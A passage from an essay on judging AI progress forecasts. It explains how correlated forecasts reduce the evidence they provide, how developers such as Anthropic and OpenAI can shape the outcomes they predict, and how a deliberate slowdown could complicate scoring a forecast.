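Forecasts about AI also tend to succeed or fail together. If a new training method improves reasoning, AI will probably beat forecasts for mathematics, programming and science at the same time. Suppose a developer makes ten forecasts and correctly gives each a 70% chance. The chance that all ten fail is about six in a million if they are independent, but 30% if they all depend on the same breakthrough. An excellent forecaster could therefore easily look like a bad one.

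Statisticians can estimate how much information linked forecasts contain. If every pair of *n* forecasts has a correlation of *r*, they are worth about this many independent ones:

> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent forecasts. Todd's comparison covers many questions, but much of the result comes from the single fact that AI progress stayed on its faster path. If progress slows in 2027, the superforecasters could look more accurate than the company leaders on the same kinds of questions.

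Developers also have some control over what they predict. Anthropic can raise the share of code that AI writes by encouraging its engineers to use Claude for everything, and Redwood Research suspected that this had already inflated the figure. OpenAI can devote more computing power to mathematics if it wants AI to make mathematical discoveries. It also decides its own risk ratings, so the survey's forecasters were partly predicting OpenAI's judgement about itself. When such forecasts come true, they are stronger evidence that a developer can carry out its plans than that it understands where AI is heading.

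A developer's control over its own pace can also make its forecast fail. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. If Anthropic did this and powerful AI arrived in 2028, its forecast would have failed partly because the company changed its behaviour. So far this would be a weak excuse, because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Anthropic could prevent a dispute over why its forecast failed by giving two dates now, one for development at full speed and one for the slower pace that Amodei wants.
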